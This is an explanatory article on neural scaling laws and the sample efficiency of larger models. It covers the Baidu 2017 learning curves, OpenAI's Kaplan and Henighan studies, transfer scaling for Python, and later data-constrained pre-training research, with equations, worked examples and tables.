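# OpenAI's scaling laws and the sample efficiency of larger models

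## What does it mean to learn from fewer examples, and what did Baidu find in 2017?

Neural scaling laws are equations that relate a trained neural network's error to the network's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Researchers obtain them by training many networks of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu did this for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI later concentrated on language in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and reported that larger models reach a given level of performance with less training text than smaller ones.

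A model is more sample-efficient if it needs less training data to reach a fixed level of error. Sample efficiency matters more now because text is becoming scarce relative to computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows about 3%, while the computation developers use for pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, grows fourfold.

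### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is its average error on text outside the training data, so a lower loss is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. No model could predict every next word, so some of the loss is irreducible.

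Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights adjusted during training. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, out of this count because the trends are cleaner without them.

A model that trains on the same data many times may overfit, meaning that it begins to fit the peculiarities of those examples. Its loss on the training data keeps falling, while its loss on new text stops improving and then rises. Early stopping means ending training when the loss on new text stops falling. Regularization covers other techniques for limiting overfitting, such as weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters toward zero.

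In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss L and dataset size D, the relation is L = a × D^b, where b is negative if more data helps. On logarithmic axes it forms a straight line with slope b, and a sets the line's height. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent b of −0.0656 for word-level language models. Ten times the data therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.0656, or about 0.86, a cut of 14%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 14%. At this rate, halving the loss would take roughly 39,000 times the data.

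Numbers like these fit a common complaint that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, needs a lot of data. In *Deep Learning*, the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) put "data hungry" first in a list of ten weaknesses. He observed that people can learn an invented word from a single definition, while neural networks do best with thousands to billions of examples. "In problems where data are limited, deep learning often is not an ideal solution," he wrote. Marcus compared machines with people, whereas scaling studies compare models with one another, so a large model may need far less text than a small one and still need far more than a child.

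### Four different quantities

Claims about learning from less data can refer to any of the following.

- The number of training steps needed to reach a given loss. A step is one update of the parameters, which the training program makes after the model has processed a batch of tokens. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, up to a point, so a run with fewer steps may still process just as much text.
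- The number of tokens that a model must process to reach the loss when it uses each token only once. This is the relevant count where fresh text is plentiful.
- The size of a fixed dataset from which a model can reach the loss, if it may go over that dataset repeatedly. Overfitting sets the limit here.
- The rate at which the amount of data should grow as the compute budget grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × model size × tokens processed, so for a fixed budget a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens.

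A model can process many more tokens during training than its dataset contains. A standard run by Kaplan and colleagues had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens in all. The dataset had about 22 billion tokens, so the model went over the text about six times.

Sample efficiency can be measured in steps, tokens processed or dataset size. It does not by itself determine how much the data should grow with the budget. Suppose a model twice as large as another reaches the same loss with 30% fewer tokens. The larger model is more sample-efficient, but it uses 1.4 times as much compute because each token takes twice as much compute to process. Whether it is the better use of the budget depends on how fast the token savings grow as the target loss falls.

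Hestness and colleagues distinguish learning curves, which show how much training data a family of models needs to reach a given accuracy, from training curves, which show how many iterations one model needs to learn one dataset. Their results are learning curves, so they apply to the case where the dataset is fixed and can be reused.

### How the Baidu team measured learning curves

The experiments took roughly 50 years of graphics processor time. In each domain, the team picked recent, highly accurate models and a large training set, then shuffled the data and split it into shards of increasing size. The shards might hold 0.1%, 0.2%, and 0.4% of the data, and so on across two or three orders of magnitude. The team scored all the models on a single validation set that did not overlap with any shard.

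The team removed most regularization so that it would not mask a model's capacity. The published translation results kept one form, dropout, but the exponents were similar without it. For the smallest shard, the team searched over the number and width of layers to find the model with the lowest validation loss. They used that model's size to estimate the best size for the next shard, trained a range of models around that estimate, and again kept the best. In most cases they also searched over batch sizes and learning rates.

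Letting the model grow with the data greatly changes the exponents. When the team held model size fixed in translation, error followed a power law plus a constant, which is the error that remains once the model has run out of capacity. The exponents were −0.360 for a model with 17 million parameters and −0.300 for one with 48 million. The curve through the best model for each shard was much flatter, at −0.128, but stayed straight for longer. The exponents below all describe curves of this last kind. The last column is calculated from the exponent.

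| Domain | Model | Error measure | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | LSTM with attention | Tokens wrong | −0.128 | 26% |
| Language modeling, words | LSTM | Loss | −0.066 | 14% |
| Language modeling, words | Recurrent highway network | Loss | −0.070 | 15% |
| Language modeling, characters | Recurrent highway network | Loss | −0.094 | 19% |
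| Image classification | ResNet | Images wrong | −0.309 | 51% |
| Image classification | ResNet | Loss | −0.350 | 55% |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | Characters wrong | −0.299 | 50% |
| Speech recognition | Attention model | Characters wrong | −0.296 | 49% |

LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and recurrent highway networks process text one item at a time, carrying a memory forward. ResNets are deep networks for processing images.

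The exponent depends on the error measure as well as the domain, so comparing the rows takes some care. For images, the share of cases where the right label was missing from the model's top five guesses fell with an exponent of −0.488, much faster than the share where the first guess was wrong. Even so, additional data helped least in language. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would cut error by 68% or 90% for each tenfold increase in data.

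The power law also has limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image models did no better than guessing. With enough data, the curve should flatten as it approaches the irreducible error, although the team did not reach that region in any real application.

### The best model size for each dataset

The search also gave the size of the best model for each shard. For two-layer word LSTMs, that size grew as the dataset size to the power 0.69, so the best model for ten times the data was about 4.9 times as large. The exponent was 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs, between 0.78 and 0.92 for character models, depending on the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), and 0.57 for ResNets. In every case the dataset grew faster than the best model, the opposite of what Kaplan and colleagues later reported.

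In the speech experiments, a model too small for its data gained almost nothing from additional recordings, while larger models could still learn from them. The Deep Speech 2 version with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. A version with 6 million parameters kept improving until around 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed close to the best-fit trend up to even larger datasets.

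The Baidu study found a best model size for each dataset, but it did not establish that ever larger models learn more from the same data. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, notes that the Baidu team offered no formula to predict error from model size and data together, and had to run a computationally demanding search at large scale to find its best models. In his own experiments on images and text, he varied both. With the dataset fixed, error at first fell as models grew, then leveled off at a point that depended on the amount of data, and eventually rose.

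Baidu's decision to remove regularization may also have affected which model size did best. Kim and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. Under standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Once they tuned the weight decay for each size, to as much as 30 times the usual value, loss fell steadily with size across all four models they tried, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that the best size depends partly on the training recipe. The data still limit performance, since the fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 however large the model becomes.

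### Better models shifted the curve without steepening it

Changes to the model made surprisingly little difference to the slopes. Four-layer word LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than two-layer ones, but both improved at the same relative rate with more data, as did recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. In character modeling, switching optimizers lowered the whole curve by about 5% and left its slope nearly unchanged. At an exponent of −0.094, a 5% reduction in loss has the same effect as using about 1.7 times as much data. Improvements of this type therefore raise sample efficiency by the same factor at any dataset size.

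A steeper curve would require a model to learn progressively more from each additional example. The Baidu team wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent" and suggested that future work look at how researchers handle the data, such as by filtering or augmenting it. They suspected that the exponents came from the structure of each problem domain, but had no theory to predict them.

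*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives such a theory for text. It uses two measurable properties of text. Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, as n^−β, and uncertainty about the next token, given n tokens of context, falls toward its floor as n^−γ. With P training tokens, the sampling noise in any estimated correlation is about 1/√P, so a model can detect only correlations stronger than that, which extend to a distance proportional to P^(1/2β). Putting that distance into the formula for uncertainty gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/2β). The prediction closely matched the measured slopes of the learning curves for two types of language model on two small datasets, with no parameters fitted to those curves. The theory assumes that the network quickly learns whatever lies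 within the usable distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect of deep networks but not of shallow ones.

Researchers disagree about whether architecture can change the slope. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so near-term gains must come from lowering the curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found experimental evidence that architecture can change the slope. They compared LSTMs with Transformers, which have since replaced them in language modeling. After an adjustment for irreducible loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times to reach 2.5, a widening gap that shows the slopes differ. Most of the later Transformer refinements that they tested did not affect the slope. Chen, Vegesna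 and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that adding layers during training does steepen it, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 operations and by more at larger scales.

These two experiments show how loss changes with compute, while Baidu's exponents describe how it changes with dataset size, so the experiments do not directly overturn the 2017 measurements. They do weaken the general rule that many readers took from those measurements. In language modeling, the Baidu team had compared only recurrent networks and had not tested a Transformer.

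## How did Kaplan et al. show that larger models need fewer tokens?

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Transformers, networks in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They trained on WebText2, a collection of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. It held 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, of which the team set aside 660 million to measure the loss. For experiments on limited data, they trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

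A network of a given size can have a few wide layers or many narrow ones, but Kaplan et al. found that this choice had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower ones. They could therefore compare models by size alone.

### Evidence on steps, tokens and dataset size

Kaplan et al.'s most direct evidence is a set of learning curves for models with about a thousand to a billion parameters. Larger models processed fewer tokens before reaching a given loss. They then picked several loss values and worked out how many training steps and tokens each model needed to reach them. Both numbers fell steeply as model size increased. The smallest model able to reach a given loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one.

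That comparison is between extremes. A model barely large enough to reach a given loss approaches it very slowly, and much of the gain therefore comes from making the model larger than that minimum.

In a separate experiment, the team varied model size and dataset size together. They let the models reuse the text, applied 10% dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and used early stopping. The following equation fits the results:

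L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D_c/D]^0.103

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct tokens, N_c is 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c is 1.8 × 10^13. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. With a billion distinct tokens, the equation gives a loss of 2.96 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.79 for one with a billion. An infinitely large model would reach 2.74. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same dataset, but increasing its size stops helping once data becomes the main limit.

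### Critical batch size

The number of tokens processed is the number of steps times the batch size, so comparing models requires a common standard for the batch size. At each step, the training program uses the batch to estimate how to change the parameters. Small batches give noisy estimates, so doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of steps and adds few tokens to the total. Once the estimate is good, enlarging the batch further mostly wastes tokens.

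The critical batch size marks the transition. Earlier OpenAI work had found that, for a fixed loss, the number of steps S and the number of tokens processed E obey

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min is the fewest steps that could reach the loss, with very large batches, and E_min is the fewest tokens, with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at exactly this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of tokens.

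Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for two Transformers and found that it depended on the loss but not on model size. They fit it as 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens, where L is the loss, so it roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. For their largest models, the critical batch size reached 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training. Because models of all sizes have the same critical batch size at a given loss, a larger model that needs half as many minimum steps as a smaller one to reach that loss also needs half as many minimum tokens.

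### A worked example at a loss of 3.0

With fresh text in ample supply, the loss depends on model size and training time:

L(N,S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

In this fit N_c is 6.5 × 10^13, S_c is 2,100, and S is the minimum number of steps. The first term is the loss the model would reach after unlimited training. The second is the gap that remains after S steps, and it does not depend on model size. All models therefore close the gap at the same rate, but a larger model approaches a lower final loss. It reaches any given loss in fewer steps because that loss is further above its final loss.

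To reach a loss of 3.0, a model with 100 million parameters, whose limit is 2.80, must shrink the gap between its loss and that limit to 0.20. This takes about 17,800 steps. The critical batch size at this loss is about 1.07 million tokens, so those steps use 19 billion tokens. A model with a billion parameters has a limit of 2.35, so its gap only has to shrink to 0.65, which takes about 3,700 steps and 3.9 billion tokens.

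The table extrapolates the calculation to 10 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes tested. The compute column applies when the model uses each token once. The last column comes from the L(N,D) equation, for the case where the model can reuse the text.

| Parameters | Minimum steps | Minimum tokens, each used once | Compute (operations) | Distinct tokens needed with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
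| 100 million | 17,800 | 19 billion | 1.1 × 10^19 | 0.76 billion |
| 1 billion | 3,700 | 3.9 billion | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.46 billion |
| 10 billion | 2,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.43 billion |

The first tenfold increase in size cuts the tokens needed by a factor of almost five but doubles the compute. The second cuts the tokens by less than half and raises the compute more than fivefold. By the same equation, the model that reaches a loss of 3.0 with the least compute has about 145 million parameters and processes about 12 billion tokens. Larger models need fewer tokens but more compute. A model with fewer than about 41 million parameters would never reach that loss, however long it trained.

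These token counts are minimums, and a run at the critical batch size would process twice as many. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that the equation breaks down for very large models because it does not describe the earliest part of training. For an infinitely large model, it gives about half a billion tokens, or about 1,500 steps at the team's standard batch size. Those steps all fall within the 3,000-step warm-up period, which the fit excludes.

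Reusing the text reduces the number of distinct tokens a model needs, from 3.9 billion to less than half a billion for the billion-parameter model. It also reduces the advantage of size. Increasing a model from 100 million to a billion parameters saves about 40% of the distinct tokens, and the next tenfold increase saves only 7%.

### Why a larger model can need both less data and more

Kaplan and colleagues found that a larger model needs less data to reach a given loss, but more data to reach the best loss it is capable of. Their finding that larger models need larger datasets is about reaching that best loss, so it does not contradict their main result.

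The example shows both. The model with 100 million parameters can approach a loss of 2.80 but never go below it. The model with a billion parameters reaches 2.80 after about 9 billion tokens and can continue toward 2.35. It needs more data than that only to get below 2.80, which the smaller model cannot do.

For the second target, the team estimated how much data a model needs to come within about 0.02 of the loss it would reach with unlimited text. They chose 0.02 because runs that differ only in their random starting point vary by about that much. By their estimate, a model with N parameters needs roughly 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens, or 4 billion for a model with 100 million parameters and 23 billion for one with a billion. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times the data.

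Baidu's results suggest the opposite. Their exponent of 0.69 for two-layer word LSTMs means that the dataset must grow as model size to the power 1.45. A model eight times as large would need about 20 times as much data.

Baidu's law gives the best model size for a fixed dataset, beyond which a larger model does worse. OpenAI's researchers instead fixed a model and asked how much data would nearly eliminate overfitting. Their L(N,D) equation has no best model size, because adding parameters always lowers the loss, if only slightly.

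The OpenAI team also kept the regularization that Baidu had mostly removed, and the two teams used different kinds of networks. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, and Kaplan and colleagues note the disagreement without explaining it. They also point out that their rule for avoiding overfitting does not give the best use of compute, which requires a separate calculation.

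### What the team left uncertain

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to derive their equations from, so they could not say when the equations would stop working. They called the trends with model size and compute "especially mysterious". The L(N,D) equation fitted poorly on the smallest dataset, which had about 22 million tokens and took only 40 training steps to pass over once.

They also kept dropout at 10% rather than tuning it for each model and dataset, and acknowledged that better regularization could change the results. This matters most for the last column of the table, because larger models overfit more easily and benefit more from tuning.

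The token counts are also uncertain because the team did not try higher learning rates (larger changes to the parameters at each step) for runs that stop early. A run planned to stop at a loss of 3.0 might therefore reach it with fewer tokens than the equation gives.

### Does size still help when a small dataset is repeated many times?

Several groups have since tested the case that the OpenAI team left open. They repeated a small dataset many times, tuned the regularization separately for each model size, and found that larger models kept improving, at least up to about 1.5 billion parameters.

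In the broadest test, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers of five sizes on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens of web text. For each of the 20 combinations of model size and token count, they searched for the best number of passes over the data, learning rate and weight decay. The losses on 100 million tokens were as follows.

| Training on 100 million tokens | 72M parameters | 140M | 257M | 664M | 1.4B |
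|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 5.30 |
| Repeated, with tuned settings | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.34 |

With a single pass, larger models mostly did worse. One pass over so little text is only about 380 steps at this study's batch size, which probably left the models in the early phase of training that the OpenAI equation does not cover. With repeated passes and tuning, each increase in size lowered the loss. The usual weight decay is 0.1, but the smallest model did best with 0.4 and 32 passes, and the largest with 3.2 and 16 passes.

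According to the equation Xu and colleagues fitted to all 20 combinations, the 72-million-parameter model needs about 400 million distinct tokens to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million. The larger model, about 20 times the size, is thus more sample-efficient, needing about a quarter of the data. Larger models also gain more from additional text. Going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.26 for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

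Stronger regularization helped the larger models most. Xu and colleagues added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier ones randomly hidden. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, the technique is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct data.

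Their work builds on that of Kim and colleagues, whose largest model overtook the smaller ones only after they tuned the weight decay. Trained on 200 million tokens, that model reached a loss that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match. The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. However, their largest model had only 16 layers, while the next largest had 24, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

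Large batches can also hide the benefit of a larger model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, October 2026) trained three models on a pool of a billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. With batches of about 262,000 tokens, the loss was 3.332 for 153 million parameters, 3.093 for 474 million and 2.977 for 1.5 billion. With batches eight times as large, the two larger models had almost the same loss, at 3.136 for 474 million parameters and 3.124 for 1.5 billion.

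Min suggests that the noise in small batches acts as regularization. In ordinary single-pass training, a batch below the critical size mainly makes training slower. When the text repeats, the smaller batch can also lead to a better final model, but training takes many steps. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained this way on 10 trillion distinct tokens, could take more than 20 years to approach its best loss.

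There is some evidence that the gain from a single larger model eventually ends. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens with increasing amounts of compute, choosing the model size and number of passes over the data for each amount. With fixed settings, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 and then rose. Adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the scale of each run lowered the loss and delayed the rise, but did not prevent it.

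That result is weaker evidence against size than it may seem. Baron and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest runs from smaller runs, and they suggest the rise may come from extrapolating too far. The other three groups searched directly for good settings at each size. More compute in this experiment could also mean more passes over the data, not only a larger model.

Even where a larger model helps, an ensemble may make better use of a small dataset. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a loss below 3.43, their estimate of the limit for a single model of any size. Baron and colleagues used ensembles to bring the loss on 100 million tokens below 3.20, and it kept falling as they added compute.

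### Possible explanations

One explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, from common to rare, and that either its size or its data can limit how many it learns. A larger model can then learn the same number of skills from less text. Xu and colleagues base their equation on this explanation. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs and found that the loss on each token tends to fall in one short burst. These bursts are spread out over training, which explains why the overall curve is smooth but does not directly explain why larger models learn faster.

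## Does the effect extend to images, mathematics and fine-tuning?

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the text experiments on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). In every domain, larger Transformers reached a given loss in fewer training steps.

The team turned each kind of data into a sequence of tokens, which a model could predict one at a time, as with text. An image became a list of color values, three for each pixel, so a picture of 32 × 32 pixels had 3,072 tokens. The image set contained about 100 million pictures from the web, and the video set contained about 100 hours of footage, which a separate network first compressed to 256 tokens per frame. The mathematics problems covered algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other topics, and only the characters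 of the answer counted toward the loss. The models ranged from about 10,000 parameters to 3 billion, though the team did not train the largest size in every domain.

Within each domain, models of all sizes used the same batch size, so fewer steps also meant fewer tokens. But the team did not measure the critical batch size for these data, so it did not estimate the minimum number of tokens each model needed.

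### Irreducible loss

For text, Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a pure power law, in which the loss would eventually fall to zero. The new data needed an additional constant:

L(N) = L_∞ + (N_0/N)^α

Here L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model gets. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent α.

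| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent α | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.22 | 40% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Mathematics, harder than the training problems | 0.28 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Text | None found | 0.070 | 15% |

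By these fits, a billion-parameter model has almost nothing left to learn about the smallest images, which are 8 × 8. Its reducible loss is about 4 nats per image, compared with an irreducible loss of about 600 nats. For 32 × 32 images, the reducible loss is still about 360 nats per image.

Henighan and colleagues interpret the irreducible loss as the randomness of the data. This assumes that an infinitely large Transformer trained on unlimited data would model the data perfectly. The interpretation fails for mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. The fitted constant for mathematics is also unstable, at 0.28 when the team varied model size and 0.14 when it varied compute.

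### The limit set by dataset size

If a model uses each token only once, the number of tokens it has processed is also the size of its dataset. Henighan and colleagues could therefore compare a model's learning curve during a single pass over small images with L(D), the lowest loss that models reached on a dataset of D tokens when they could go over it repeatedly and stop early.

The learning curves all lay above L(D), because one pass does not extract everything a model could learn from the data. Larger models had curves closer to L(D), which means they learn more from a single pass. They cannot do better than L(D), however, and this limits how much size can improve sample efficiency.

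Kaplan and colleagues' equations give a rough estimate of how far text models are from that bound. An infinitely large model that can reuse its data needs about 0.42 billion distinct tokens to reach a loss of 3.0. A model with 100 million parameters that uses each token once needs about 45 times as many. The ratio falls to about 9 for a billion parameters and 5 for 10 billion, although the last figure is an extrapolation.

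Henighan and colleagues saw the same pattern in text but could only approximate the limit, because they took L(D) from the earlier study, whose models had trained on slightly different text with half the context length. They estimated the resulting error at about 2% of the loss, equivalent to changing the amount of data by roughly 20%.

The limit, L(D), also depends on the training recipe. Better regularization, such as the tuned weight decay of Kim and colleagues, lowers it and leaves more room for larger models to improve.

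### Image classification and harder mathematics

To test whether better image prediction helped with other tasks, the team took models trained on 32 × 32 images and fine-tuned them (trained them further) to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For comparison, the team trained models of the same sizes from scratch on the classification task.

Larger pre-trained models learned the task faster and ended with fewer errors. Their error rate followed a power law in model size and kept falling even at sizes where the loss on image prediction had almost leveled off. Models trained from scratch overfitted, and the larger ones did not learn faster. For the smallest models, pre-training made almost no difference.

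A larger model does not necessarily need fewer labeled images. The result for models trained from scratch may partly reflect the training settings, since in later experiments on repeated text, large models needed much stronger regularization than small ones. Henighan and colleagues did not report a comparable search over regularization settings for ImageNet.

The mathematics experiments tested a different kind of generalization, to difficulty levels outside the training range. The team trained models on generated problems at levels 3 to 10, then tested them on levels 1 to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had reached a lower training loss. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well at every level.

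A larger model therefore needs fewer training problems to reach a given score on hard problems, because it reaches the corresponding training loss sooner. At the same training loss, it extrapolates no better than a smaller model. The same was true of images. A model's loss on ImageNet images depended on its loss on the original web images, and its size had no separate effect.

### How much data is pre-training worth?

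The ImageNet result suggested that large models benefit most from pre-training. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured that benefit for Python code. They trained some Transformers on Python from scratch. They pre-trained others on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other languages such as C and Java, and then fine-tuned them on Python. The full Python dataset had 22 billion characters, and they also used much smaller subsets.

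With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they grew. Pre-trained models continued to improve.

The team expressed this advantage as effective data transferred, D_T. It is the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the fine-tuned model. For example, a text-trained model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, had a D_T about 1,000 times the size of its fine-tuning dataset. The results fit the equation

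D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. The constants depend on the pre-training data.

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The equation is approximate. For the model with 40 million parameters, it gives a D_T of about 470 times the fine-tuning data, half the figure the team read from its curves.

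Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, for both kinds of pre-training. Using ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by about 1.5 after pre-training on text, and by 1.25 after pre-training on the mix. Because D_T grows more slowly than the amount of fine-tuning data, D_F, pre-training helps most, in relative terms, when fine-tuning data is scarce.

Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. They estimated that pre-training a model of that size on text is equivalent to about 3.7 × 10^8 characters of Python before any fine-tuning, or 4.1 × 10^9 if the pre-training data also includes other code. They called these estimates speculative because the model is about 100 times larger than any they had tested. Their equation gives zero when D_F, the amount of fine-tuning data, is zero,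 so they set it to a single character instead.

Some of the apparent transfer might have come from stray Python in the English text. The largest models performed as if Python made up about 0.3% of that text, so the team added 0.3% Python to it. If stray code had explained the result, this would have doubled the effective amount of Python, but the effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5. The team concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

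### What effective data transferred leaves out

D_T compares two models of equal size, so it measures what pre-training adds. It does not directly give how much less fine-tuning data a large model needs than a small one, which would require an equation for the loss itself.

Hernandez and colleagues suggested replacing the dataset size in Kaplan and colleagues' L(N,D) with D_T. When data are the only bottleneck, keeping the loss fixed would then mean keeping D_T fixed. For models pre-trained on text, using ten times as many parameters would reduce the loss about as much as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data. That would be a large gain in sample efficiency, but L(N,D) fitted the team's models trained from scratch on Python too poorly to support the calculation.

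The team tested the transfer equation on only one target language, Python, and mostly kept training settings chosen for English text. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished warming up. The equation also holds only when Python is scarce, which the team defined as at most a tenth of the amount a model would need to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. With more Python than that, the equation no longer fit the results well, especially for models pre-trained on the mix of text and code.

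Pre-training could even do harm when there was plenty of Python to train on. Models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The team called this ossification, on the idea that pre-training leaves the parameters in a state that adapts poorly to new data. Small fine-tuned models failed to catch up even with 10 to 100 times the data they should have needed. The team did not test whether better tuning would fix the problem, and noted that large models might behave differently.

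### Later tests of the transfer law

Later work confirms that pre-training saves data, but the effect of model size varies. The clearest counterexample is *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026), which fitted the same equation to Transformers that read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fine-tuning reduced the data needed on all six tasks, but the exponent on model size was negative on every task, so pre-training saved less data for larger models.

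The exponent on fine-tuning data differed too. It was 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, which is far from the pre-training task, and between 1.78 and 2.59 for three tasks closer to it. An exponent above 1 means the relative benefit grows with more fine-tuning data, the reverse of the Python result.

One possible reason is that these models were pre-trained to assign just six diagnostic labels, whereas the Python models were pre-trained to predict text. Elsewhere in the study, Li and colleagues found that models trained on labels were limited mainly by the amount of data and gained little from size. The negative exponents are therefore evidence against a universal value of β, but weaker evidence about language models.

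In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) described image classification error after fine-tuning as a constant plus three power-law terms, one each for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data. Under that equation, a larger model needs fewer fine-tuning images to reach a given error. Pre-training data had the largest influence and fine-tuning data the smallest. The models had only 2.5 to 38 million parameters.

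The benefit also depends heavily on the target data. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on five datasets, starting from different points in its pre-training. For each dataset, he estimated a "transfer gap", which reflects how much fine-tuning could still improve the model after unlimited pre-training. The gap ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia about an invented world. He used only one model size, so he could not test β.

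### Is ossification a problem for larger models?

There is evidence of related problems in models far larger than those in the Python study. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

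Springer and colleagues attribute this to parameters becoming increasingly sensitive to any change, so that fine-tuning disrupts what the model has already learned. Ossification suggests almost the opposite, a model that changes too little. The comparisons also differ, since the Python study compared pre-training with none, while Springer and colleagues compared more pre-training with less.

*EvoLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Gains from general pre-training leveled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and more pre-training sometimes hurt performance after specialized training. A 4-billion-parameter model pre-trained on only 80 billion tokens did worse after specialized training than a 1-billion-parameter model, and size brought clear gains only once pre-training was close to saturation. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates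 Scaling* (2025), a scaling study of two-stage pre-training, likewise found diminishing returns from further training a model that had already been trained for very long.

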